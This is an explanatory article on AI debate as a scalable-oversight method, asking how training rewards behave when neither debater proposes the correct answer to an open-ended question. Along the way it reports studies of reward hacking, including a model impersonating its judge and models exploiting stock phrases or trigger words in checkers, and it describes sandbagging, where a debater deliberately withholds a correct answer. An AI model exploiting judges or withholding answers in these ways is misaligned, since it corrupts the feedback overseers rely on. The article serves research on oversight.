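# When neither AI debater proposes a correct answer to an open-ended question

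## How does a debate about an open-ended question work?

AI debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems. Two systems argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict determines which one is rewarded. Training then makes winning behaviour more likely. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, which is research on how to give accurate feedback to AI systems that are better than their supervisors at a task.

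Most experiments have given the debaters a short list of answers that includes the correct one. Questions outside the laboratory seldom come with such a list. If someone asks why a service failed, for example, the debaters have to propose answers themselves, and both may be wrong. The judge then has to choose between two wrong answers, and training still rewards the debater who wins.

### Why a weaker judge might be enough

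Irving and colleagues begin by ranking tasks by difficulty. A person can demonstrate some tasks. Others the person cannot perform but can recognise when they are done well, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. On still harder tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for the judge to notice, and ordinary training runs into reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* when they trained a model to answer mathematics questions for a weaker AI judge, with no opponent. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained passages in which it impersonated the judge or an opponent.

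Debate adds an opponent who is as capable as the answer's author and has a reason to expose flaws in the answer. The judge then only has to recognise a flaw once the opponent has pointed it out. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

Irving and colleagues use an example about prime numbers to show how a debate might help a judge settle a question the judge couldn't answer alone. A debater claims to know how many primes there are below some enormous number, which is far too many for the judge to count. The debater must also say how many of them lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent says which. The debater splits that half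 again, the opponent again picks a part with a wrong count, and so on until a single number is left, which the judge can test. The judge only has to do some addition and this one small check. Irving and colleagues generalise the example with an analogy to complexity theory, in which debaters with unlimited computing power guide a very limited judge to the right verdict.

The motivation Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give is that verifying a solution is easier than finding one. This is a reason for hope about the judge, who has to verify a solution, but the debaters still have to find one.

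### One debate, from question to update

Suppose an online service goes down, and the engineers know that one of the last 400 code changes caused the outage. Change 217 caused it, but nobody has established that yet, and the judge cannot study all 400 changes.

In the 2018 version of debate, both debaters receive the question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. In this example, debater A blames change 90 and debater B blames change 301. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A points out that change 90 touched the component that failed. B objects that the component ran for a while with change 90 in place before anything broke. A replies that the trouble needed time to build up, and that change 301 has no visible connection to the failure. The judge reads the exchange and names A the winner because change 90 is the simpler explanation.

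Reinforcement learning then uses the reward to adjust the model's internal weights so that outputs that earned more reward become more likely. Kenton and colleagues (2026), for instance, had their model produce several responses from the same point in a debate, so that training could favour those that earned more reward. After the debate about the outage, the model will be slightly more likely to blame a change that touched the failing component. The verdict carried no information about change 217, since neither debater mentioned it.

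Irving and colleagues note that after training, a user can stop at the opening answers and take one of them. The rest of the debate serves to improve those answers during training. A judge could become very good at telling good arguments from bad ones while the model kept blaming change 90. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) therefore measures final performance by the accuracy of the debater who proposes answers, which can differ from the judge's accuracy.

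### Who gets paid, and who plays

The reward is usually constant-sum, meaning that the two debaters share a fixed total, so whatever one gains the other loses. Kenton and colleagues (2026) asked their judge for eight independent verdicts on each debate. If a fraction *r* of the verdicts favoured the first debater, that debater received *r* and the opponent received 1 − *r*, so a six-to-two split gave them 0.75 and 0.25. They also penalised debaters for breaking format or length rules. Irving and colleagues describe a zero-sum game, in which the two rewards add up to zero instead of one. This difference doesn't affect how the debaters should play, because adding a constant to both rewards does not change which strategy is best.

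Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both behave honestly, but thought this made matters worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty to use in the reward, and two debaters with a shared interest could settle on lies that sound consistent. Debaters with opposed interests each have a motive to expose the other. But the total reward then doesn't depend on the overall quality of the debate, so the debaters split the same amount whether they propose two correct answers, one, or none.

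The other standard ingredient is self-play, in which one model plays both debaters, with different instructions for each role, and learns from both. Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained this way and kept the judge fixed throughout. Self-play is attractive partly because it matches the sides evenly. A debater much stronger than its opponent could tell lies that the opponent cannot refute, and using two copies of one model reduces this risk. Self-play also keeps the opponent at the right difficulty, since a beginner faces a beginner and each role has to improve as the other does. It had already produced superhuman players of Go, where the winner is decided by rules that the players cannot influence.

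### Two answers, or one answer and a critic

The debate about the outage was a two-answer debate, in which each debater proposed and defended its own answer. The judge had to give a pick-one verdict, naming one debater the winner. Irving and colleagues explain the appeal of this form with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. If the judge can rank any two destinations and both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins only by opening with the best destination in the world, because otherwise Bob can name a better one.

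This argument works only if Bob has a better destination to propose. Against a perfect opponent, debater A would have lost as soon as it blamed change 90, because B would have answered with 217, but B answered with 301. The debaters can't easily correct their answers during the debate, either. In the vacation example, if Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, Irving and colleagues say that Bob should win, because his answer was a sufficient reply to her original one. Their rule is sensible, since a debate stays short only if it follows a single line of argument. But under the same rule, a debater who first notices change 217 in the middle of the debate would lose by saying so.

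The other form is proposer-critic debate. One debater proposes an answer, the other argues that it is wrong, and the judge gives a single-answer verdict on whether it is correct. Arcadia Alignment uses the sequence of proposal, critique, rebuttal and judgement. The critic need not offer an answer of its own. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the critic's contribution as a check on the proposed answer, not another attempt at the task. In that paper, the critic may also agree with the proposer, and both can win or both can lose, so the debate is not a strict contest. Kenton and colleagues (2026) tried one set of instructions that told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but they kept its reward at 1 − *r*. Late in training the critic rarely conceded anything, so its reward matters more than its instructions.

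In the outage case, the proposer blames change 90, and the critic argues that this change cannot be responsible. The judge can correctly rule the proposer's answer "wrong" even if nobody has heard of change 217, the actual cause. This is better than having to choose between 90 and 301, which are both wrong, but the engineers still do not know what broke their service.

It can be hard for a judge to establish even that an answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues (2026) told their judge to assess the final answer, not the quality of the reasoning. A critic who finds a flaw in the reasoning has therefore not shown that the answer is wrong, and the judge may have to work out the correct answer alone to be sure. Likewise, a bad argument that change 90 is at fault does not show that it isn't, so the critic needs evidence about the change itself.

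### What a list of options guarantees

Experimenters have often given debaters answers to defend instead of having them find their own. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) built nine tasks from existing sets of questions. When a set was multiple-choice, they generally kept the correct answer, picked one wrong answer at random, and assigned a debater to each. They also ran an "open" debate, in which one debater argued for whichever of the two answers the model would have chosen on its own. Its opponent argued for the other, so one of them still defended the correct answer.

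Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used questions about short stories that the judge could read only in quotations. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the "best distractor", the wrong option that human annotators had found most tempting. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. In their first experiment, Irving and colleagues similarly assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie, and the two debated which digit a hidden image contained.

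This is a reasonable way to test whether a judge can tell truth from falsehood, because exactly one side is right. A judge who guesses at random scores 50%, so a higher score shows some discernment. Every correct verdict also rewards a debater for defending the truth.

Without the list of answers, all of these properties disappear. If the debaters propose change 90 and change 301, and both are wrong, a flawless judge and a coin toss both score zero. No verdict can reward the correct answer, because neither debater defended it. Arnesen and colleagues also note that some positions are easier to defend than others, and when they compared debaters they ran each question twice, with the sides swapped, to cancel this out. In their experiments, a debater assigned a correct answer that was hard to defend had to defend it anyway, but a debater that writes its own answer can choose an easier one.

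Irving and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage because nobody is forced to lie, and both debaters may argue for the same true answer if they know it. They also wanted judges to reward a debater for admitting ignorance, provided that it could successfully argue that the ignorance was justified. In the outage case, the debater would have to persuade the judge that the available evidence cannot single out one change. But Irving and colleagues also recognized that debates become useless if pleading ignorance always wins.

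### How the correct answer goes missing

A both-wrong debate is a two-answer debate in which a correct answer exists but neither debater proposes it. The equivalent in proposer-critic debate is a wrong proposal met by a critic who offers no correct replacement. Questions about taste or contested values are different because they have no correct answer. Kenton and colleagues (2026) expect that judges will find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on such questions. Better searching would not help there, because there is no correct answer to find. The outage, by contrast, has a cause that the debaters could in principle have named.

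Change 217 might fail to come up in three ways. The simplest is search failure, in which the debaters look for it and don't find it. This is common enough on hard tasks. The stronger models that Elasky and colleagues used as debaters solved only about 60 to 74% of the programming and logic problems on their own.

A debater may instead have found change 217 and dropped it because it was too hard to defend. Perhaps the change altered something far from the failing component and caused the failure through a long chain of effects, which a judge with little time would not follow. A debater can make a better case for change 90 in three sentences, so a debater aiming only to win will propose that one. The judge may never learn of the switch, since in experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues (2026) the debaters reason in private before they speak.

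The last possibility is withholding, also called sandbagging: a debater found change 217 but deliberately kept it back for some purpose other than winning this debate. This differs from dropping a difficult answer in how the debater would respond to a better judge. If the judge were skilled enough to follow the long chain of effects, a debater that only wanted to win would propose change 217, while one that was withholding would still blame change 90. With the actual judge, all three debaters produce the same transcript.

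## How often will neither debater have the correct answer?

Suppose each debater finds the correct answer to a question with probability *p*, ignoring for now debaters that find it but withhold it. If the two searches are independent, both fail with probability (1 − *p*)². Solo success rates in Elasky and colleagues' experiments were 60 to 74%, so both debaters would be wrong on 16% of the problems at the lower rate and 7% at the higher. These estimates are probably too low, because debaters tend to fail on the same questions.

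### Why two copies of one model fail together

If a model has *p* = 0.9 on half of the questions and *p* = 0.1 on the other half, two copies will both be wrong on 1% of the easy half and 81% of the hard half, or 41% of all questions. The model's average *p* of 0.5 would suggest only 25%. The actual share is higher, even though the copies answer each question independently, because the same questions are hard for both.

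For two copies of one model, the true share of debates in which both are wrong is (1 − average *p*)² plus the variance of *p* across questions. In the example the variance is 0.16, which is the gap between 25% and 41%. For two different models, the covariance of their success rates replaces the variance. If the second model were good at exactly the questions the first is bad at, every question would have one debater at 0.9 and one at 0.1, and both would fail on only 9%. Two debaters who are each right half of the time can therefore both be wrong in 9%, 25% or 41% of debates, depending on how much their weak spots overlap, and the overlap is largest in self-play.

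Researchers usually report this overlap as a correlation ρ between errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the models always fail on the same questions. If each debater is wrong on a fraction *q* of the questions, both are wrong on a fraction *q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*). Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured a correlation of 0.80 between repeated samples from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. If each debater is right 80% of the time, both would be wrong in 4% of debates if their errors were independent. With Chen's correlations, this rises to 11% for two different models and 17% for two copies of one model.

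*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) found an even larger overlap between two copies of a small model on 6,000 tasks that a program could score. The copies failed 39% and 37% of the tasks. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on less than 15% of the tasks, but both failed on 36%. This exaggerates the problem for debate, because the copies ran in a chain, where the second worked from the first one's output and could inherit its mistakes. The researchers also tried a quorum of three workers instead of a chain. Of the tasks that at least one of two copies failed in the quorum, both failed about 83 to 85%, so a second copy seldom succeeded where the first had failed.

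The overlap also appears on open-ended questions with numerical answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports how far above or below the true value 15 small models' answers fell on estimation questions. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. At a correlation of 0.59, thirty answers carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. A mistake in the answer key would make every model look wrong together, but dropping the suspect questions changed the shared error by only about 5%.

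### Does a different opponent help?

Chen's two correlations suggest that a debater should face a different model instead of a copy of itself. This helps only partly, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with the 13% and 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. These figures cover only cases where both models were wrong, so they don't show how often that happens. They do suggest that in many both-wrong debates, both debaters would blame change 90, and neither could attack that answer without attacking its own.

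Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Two models that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so question difficulty explains little of the trend.

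Picking an opponent from another company does little by itself to reduce shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines leading models as judges picking the better of two responses. On one test set, errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different companies and at 0.40 within Google's Gemini family. The correlation between leading models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, was 0.07. But the open-weight models were also less accurate on that test set, so pairing them with leading models would lose the even match that self-play provides.

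Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to choose pairs of models. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, with five samples per question, and counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer beyond chance. Pairs whose open-ended responses differed most in meaning shared as many errors as pairs whose responses differed least. They also measured how differently two models put their text together, based on how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to both. This measure predicted shared errors. The excess over chance was about half as large for the most different pairs by this measure as for the most similar ones. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing such pairs improves anything.

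Human debaters' errors may overlap less than AI debaters' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Many of these numbers come from multiple-choice questions, which make it look rare for every model to fail. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Chen tested the effect of listing options by giving a pool of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without them. With the options, at least one model got each question right. Without them, every model was wrong on 10 of the 79 (12.7%), and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. When the correct answer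 is listed, a model can guess it, and among dozens of models at least one usually will.

Any two debaters from Chen's pool would both have been wrong on at least those ten questions. The best model in the pool was right on 77%, so it and any partner would both have been wrong in 13% to 23% of debates. The count is small (the 95% interval for the 12.7% is 6% to 22%), and five AI judges did the grading, but among these studies, this measurement is the closest to an open-ended debate.

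### What more attempts buy

A two-answer debate gives each question two attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Ten attempts give a 65% chance of success when *p* is 0.1, but only about 1% when *p* is 0.001. At *p* = 0.001, an even chance takes almost 700 attempts.

The formula applies to one question at a time, and *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) warns that using the average difficulty of a varied set overestimates the benefit of repeated attempts. The model from the earlier example has *p* = 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.1 on the rest. Applying the formula to its average of 0.5 gives 87.5% solved within three attempts, but the model actually solves 63.5%, because the first few attempts solve the easy questions and leave the hard ones.

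How slowly the remaining questions get solved depends on how many have a very small *p*. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the typical pattern, in which the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to *k*^−α, where a smaller α means more of these very hard questions. If α is 0.5, each halving of the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts. Some questions may have a *p* of exactly zero. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that the success rate then levels off at the share of questions with a *p* above zero.

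In *CUA-SWE* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had three attempts at each of 29 game-building tasks. It solved 11 (38%) on the first attempt, 17 (59%) within two and 18 (62%) within three. Independent attempts with a 38% success rate would solve 61% within two and 76% within three. If the first two attempts had been the opening answers in 29 debates, neither debater would have had a working solution in 12 of them. That is close to the number expected from independent attempts, but adding a third debater would have provided a working solution in only one more debate.

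The gain was smaller in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), where Qwen3.8-Max solved 22.8% of about 3,000 tasks with one attempt and 27.9% with three. The later attempts were less successful (the first had 685 successes, and the second and third had 737 combined), so three attempts as good as the first might have solved more tasks. Still, no attempt solved any task in 20 of the 46 task groups.

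These benchmarks count a question as solved if any attempt passes an automatic test. In a debate, the judge has to recognise the correct attempt, so the value of adding proposals also depends on how well the judge can do that.

### Rates on the hardest questions

On problems at the edge of what anyone can do, both debaters would usually be wrong. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, in one attempt with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

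In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom also gave Astra repeated attempts, often with more money. It solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. On 56 other problems it failed in all 172 attempts, so its average success rate on them is very likely below 2%. If we take these rates at face value and assume Astra can't solve any of the other problems, two copies of it would both fail on about 64 of the 68. This estimate is rough because the budgets varied and three attempts give little information about any single problem.

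Such figures quickly go out of date. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The page lists successes from all sources but not the number of failed attempts, so it gives no new value for *p*.

Failing to solve a problem on this benchmark is also different from giving a wrong answer. In all 66 of its failures in the main run, Astra reached the spending limit without a verified proof. Some of those attempts may have contained a sound idea that the model could not write out in Lean. An OpenAI model's proof settling another Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary prose, but a later version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines.

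How often both debaters fail also depends on what counts as the answer. If the judge only asked whether a conjecture is true, one debater could say yes and the other no, and one of them would be right (unless nobody can prove or disprove the conjecture). Both debaters can fail only if the answer has to include the proof. In a real debate, a debater that runs out of time still has to open with something. The benchmark does not measure how often a model in that position would offer a bad proof instead of admitting that it has none.

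### Finding an answer and checking one

All of these rates concern finding answers, and checking an answer can take far less work. Suppose the engineers with the broken service can undo one code change at a time on a copy of the service and see whether the failure goes away. If a debater blames change 217, a single test confirms it. If nobody has a suspect, testing the 400 changes in random order takes about 200 tests on average. The size of this gap depends on the problem. If the engineers could undo any group of changes at once, they could keep halving the list and find the faulty change in about nine tests, without any debate.

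Another part of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* consists of open problems with a wide gap of this kind, because nobody knows a solution but a program can check any proposed one. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems in mathematics ask for a general proof, not an object that a program can test. Even where such a program exists, it cannot show that a problem has no solution, and the collection's creators estimate that 10 to 40% of its problems have no solution of the required form.

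The engineers' test would immediately confirm the cause of the outage if run on the right change, but the judge can only ask for tests of changes that the debaters name. Those tests rule out changes 90 and 301, leaving 398 possible causes.

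## What does the reward measure when both answers are wrong?

Neither debater in the outage example has named change 217, but the judge still gives a verdict and training uses it. The table shows the rewards for two answers if the judge never mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one and picks at random between identical answers. Under the single-answer verdict, each answer has its own debate against a critic, and the critic earns whatever the proposer doesn't.

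| The two answers | Pick-one verdict | Single-answer verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 217 and 90 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 217 and 217 | ½ each on average | 1 and 1 |
| 90 and 301 | 1 for one, 0 for the other | 0 and 0 |
| 90 and 90 | ½ each on average | 0 and 0 |

### Under a pick-one verdict, a wrong answer always wins

When the real cause is change 217 but the debaters blame changes 90 and 301, the winner earns as much as it would have for finding the real cause. The judge's ability to recognise the truth doesn't determine which one wins. Two judges could both prefer 217 to every wrong answer and still disagree about whether 90 or 301 should win. Both judges would get a perfect score on a test in which one side always defends the correct answer, yet they would train different debaters.

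Debates in which both answers are wrong can affect training more than those in which the judge picks the correct answer. Suppose, with invented percentages, that a model sometimes blames a change that touched the failing component, which in this example is never the cause, and sometimes traces the failure back step by step, which finds the cause with probability *p*. When tracing succeeds, the judge prefers its answer 60% of the time. When it fails, the judge prefers its answer only 20% of the time, because a long explanation of a wrong answer is hard to follow. Against the first habit, tracing therefore earns an average reward of 0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), which is more than one half only if *p* is above 75%. If tracing finds the cause half of the time, it earns 0.4, so training favours the habit that is never right, even though the judge prefers the correct answer in 60% of the debates that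 include one.

### When is it useful to reward the better wrong answer?

A judge may have a good reason to prefer one wrong answer to another. Suppose changes 214 and 217 edited the same settings file. If a debater blames 214 and wins, the engineers will look at that file, and training will make the model more likely to look there in similar cases. The near miss narrows the search only if somebody continues from there. If the engineers undo change 214, see no improvement and go back to testing changes in random order, they have gained nothing. The wrong answer also has to be close to the right one in a way that helps the search. Change 216 is next to 217 in the numbering but may have nothing else in common with it.

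Plausibility can also be a good reason to prefer an answer. If most outages come from changes to the component that failed, a judge who knows nothing else should prefer change 90. The verdict doesn't help with this outage, but over many outages the model learns from the reward which causes are common, so it gets better at typical cases and worse at unusual ones.

The preference is not useful if change 90 wins only because it is easy to defend. Change 90 is no closer to 217 than 301 is, and it isn't necessarily a more common kind of cause.

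A preference for style has even less to do with the question. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which stock openings could sway the judge. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Rewording the responses and scoring them again can reveal such a preference. In another experiment in the survey, a model trained against a scorer of individual reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain in reward after rewording.

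Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, tested how well AI judges can tell a near miss from a worse error, using tasks where the size of an error can be measured. In one task, the model had to find the shortest route through a network. If the shortest route has length 5, a route of length 8 counts as less wrong than one of length 11. When GPT-4o compared pairs of wrong answers directly, much as a judge does in a pick-one verdict, it picked the less wrong answer 56% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The figure rose to 62% when the researchers dropped pairs where its choice changed with the order of the answers. The best result, 71%, came from asking GPT-4o to grade each answer and keeping only the tenth of the pairs with the largest difference in grades. Newer models may do better, and these judges heard no arguments from debaters. But judges that were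 worse at a task were also worse at ranking wrong answers to it, which is a bad sign for debate, where the judge is weaker than the debaters.

Even an accurate ranking of two wrong answers may not help anyone find the correct one. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, the shortest route from node 0 to node 4 is 0→3→4, with length 4. The model first proposed 0→2→3→4, with length 6, and after training it proposed 0→3→2→4, with length 5. The second route is less wrong by the measure, but each contains one of the two correct links (3→4 in the first and 0→3 in the second), so somebody looking for the shortest route would learn about as much from either.

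Yao and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on 4,000 pairs of wrong answers to prefer the answer ranked as less wrong in each pair. Its accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points on average, and from 14% to as much as 30% on the shortest-route task. This suggests that comparisons between wrong answers can move a model toward correct ones. But the gain did not depend noticeably on how accurate the rankings were. When the researchers took the rankings straight from the error measure, accuracy on the route task reached only 18 to 23%, so something other than closeness to the truth probably contributed.

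The experiment also differs from the outage because the researchers made the pairs by removing correct answers from the model's samples, so the model could already solve some of the questions. Pairs of one correct and one wrong answer helped more, with an average gain of up to 13 points.

### Both answers can lose, but then nothing separates them

A single-answer verdict does not reward a debater merely for facing an even worse answer. With a perfect judge, the proposers of 90 and 301 both earn 0.

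To see what training makes of these zeros, it helps to know how it turns rewards into updates. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times. Each response then gets an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training makes the response more likely (if positive) or less likely (if negative):

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

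The standard deviation measures how far the rewards spread around their average, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If every response in the group is wrong and earns 0, the average is also 0, and so is every advantage. The critic also gets the same reward, 1, for anything it writes against a wrong answer, so training can't favour a good critique over a bad one.

Such groups can be common. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with four responses per question. In a log of 800 groups from one run, all four responses were wrong in 55% of the groups and all four were correct in 15%, so about 70% of the groups gave no training signal. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every response failed and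 the model's performance. That correlation alone doesn't show that the missing signal did harm, since a weaker model fails on more problems anyway.

Nie and colleagues provide better evidence. They replaced the group average with a fixed rule that gives every correct response +1 and every wrong response −1. Over the same number of training steps, accuracy rose from 26% to 74% with the fixed rule and to 28% with the group average. With eight responses per question, the gap was smaller (86% against 82%), partly because larger groups are less likely to be all wrong.

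In the outage example, the fixed rule would make the model less likely to blame changes 90 and 301, but it wouldn't identify 217 as the correct answer. Suppose the model blames change 90 in 50% of attempts, 301 in 30% and 217 in 0.1%. If training lowers the share for 90 to 40% and the other answers grow in proportion, 301 rises to 36% and 217 to 0.12%. Most of the freed probability goes to other wrong answers because they were already more likely than 217. Nie and colleagues prove that all-wrong groups still raise the chance of a correct answer in expectation, as long as that chance is above zero and training can affect it.

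### A fallible judge ranks the wrong answers again

Real judges sometimes accept wrong answers, and they accept some more often than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge accepts change 90 as the cause 30% of the time and change 301 5% of the time. The model answers four times, blaming each change twice. Each response's reward is the share of the judge's votes that accept it. For simplicity, assume these shares exactly equal the rates above.

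| Response | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change 90 | 0.30 | +0.125 | +1 |
| Change 90 | 0.30 | +0.125 | +1 |
| Change 301 | 0.05 | −0.125 | −1 |
| Change 301 | 0.05 | −0.125 | −1 |

The average reward is 0.175 and the standard deviation is 0.125, so subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. Training therefore makes the model more likely to blame change 90, even though the judge rejects that answer in most of its votes. Two correct answers with reward 1 and two wrong answers with reward 0 would produce the same advantages, so training pushes toward change 90 as strongly as it would push toward a correct answer. Some versions of the method skip the division, which makes the push toward change 90 a quarter as strong as the push toward a correct answer but doesn't change its direction. So training again favors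 one wrong answer over another, although the judge assessed each answer separately.

Averaging more of the judge's votes, as Kenton and colleagues did, doesn't help. It brings the rewards in this example closer to 0.30 and 0.05, which makes the judge's preference for change 90 clearer. (Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary training algorithm, so the calculation may not describe their updates exactly.)

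The harm comes from the difference between the acceptance rates for changes 90 and 301, not from the judge making mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a judge who accepts every wrong answer to a question equally often. In its model, the direction of learning depends only on *J*, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones. Wrong answers die out if *J* is positive, with noise only slowing this down, and take over if *J* is negative. The paper's experiments on programming tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards showed the same switch at *J* = 0. If the judge accepted all wrong answers equally often, changes 90 and 301 would have the same expected reward, and chance differences between them would tend to cancel out.

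When the judge accepts some wrong answers more often than others, a positive *J* doesn't guarantee that the correct answer earns the highest reward. Suppose the judge accepts the correct answer, change 217, only 25% of the time because the explanation is long. It accepts 30% of answers that blame change 90 and 5% of other wrong answers. If a fifth of the model's wrong answers blame change 90, the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers overall, so *J* is 0.15 even though change 90 earns more than the correct answer. In a group with rewards of 0.30, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.25, where the last response names change 217, the average is 0.225. The correct response is 0.025 above the average and each response that blames change 90 is 0.075 above it, so training reinforces each of those wrong responses three times as strongly as the correct one.

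Acceptance rates this low for correct answers are more plausible on hard questions, where judges reject correct answers more often. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier rejected 49% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

Their survey also describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who altered a checker so that it accepted any response containing the word "python". Training with the altered checker ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 86% with the unaltered one. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because its advantage was too small for the model to exploit. When both debaters are wrong, there is no correct answer that could earn a higher reward, so Change 90 only has to do better than other wrong answers. An acceptance rate of 30% is enough for that.

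In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed this problem in practice. They trained a model to rate pairs of solutions, with rewards from −2 for a confident mistake to 1 for a confident correct rating. In one case, the model favoured the wrong program and earned −1, but the responses in its group averaged −1.125. The response was therefore 0.125 better than average, which gave it a positive advantage, and training reinforced it. In one batch early in training, 18% of the responses were wrong and had a positive advantage.

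Their remedy compares each response with the group average when that average is above a fixed threshold for correctness, and with the threshold otherwise. With this change, a model trained on coding tasks scored 61.7% on mathematics, up from 60.2%, but 65.5% on coding, down from 67.1%.

With a threshold of 0.5, the responses blaming changes 90 and 301 would fall short by 0.20 and 0.45, so training would discourage both, but 301 more. If the model had no other answers to shift to, the response blaming 90 would still become more likely, because it would pick up the probability that 301 lost. The threshold also has to match the judge, because training would discourage even a correct answer if the judge accepted it only 25% of the time.

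### What a critic needs to refute an answer

A critic could reduce the problem by getting the judge to reject both wrong answers, even without knowing the right one. The critic needs only one checkable fact showing that an answer fails a condition every correct answer must meet. For example, the cause of the outage must have been in place before the failure began, and undoing it must make the failure stop. If the critic shows that change 90 went live an hour after the first errors, then change 90 was not the cause.

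A flaw in the argument for an answer doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, although the method is nonsense. The same method turns 13/34 into 1/4, which is wrong. A critic could rightly object to the method in both cases, so that objection doesn't show which answer is wrong. The critic can find out by multiplying each numerator by 4, since 4 times 16 is 64, but 4 times 13 is 52, not 34. This refutes the second answer without the critic having to say what 13/34 equals.

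When no such check is available, a flaw in the reasoning is still evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose half of all proposed answers are correct, and that 10% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones come with a flawed argument. If the critic finds a flaw, the chance that the answer is correct falls from 50% to 14%. On harder questions, correct answers may come with flawed arguments more often. If half of them do, the chance falls only to 45%, and the judge learns very little from the flaw.

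The judge's instructions could avoid this difficulty by requiring sound reasoning as well as a correct answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that the judge should then reject a correct answer with flawed steps. This makes the critic's job easier, and it suits questions such as mathematical proofs, where the reasoning is the answer. But in the outage example, a debater who named change 217 and made one mistake about how it caused the failure would lose, even though the engineers could have used that answer to fix the service.

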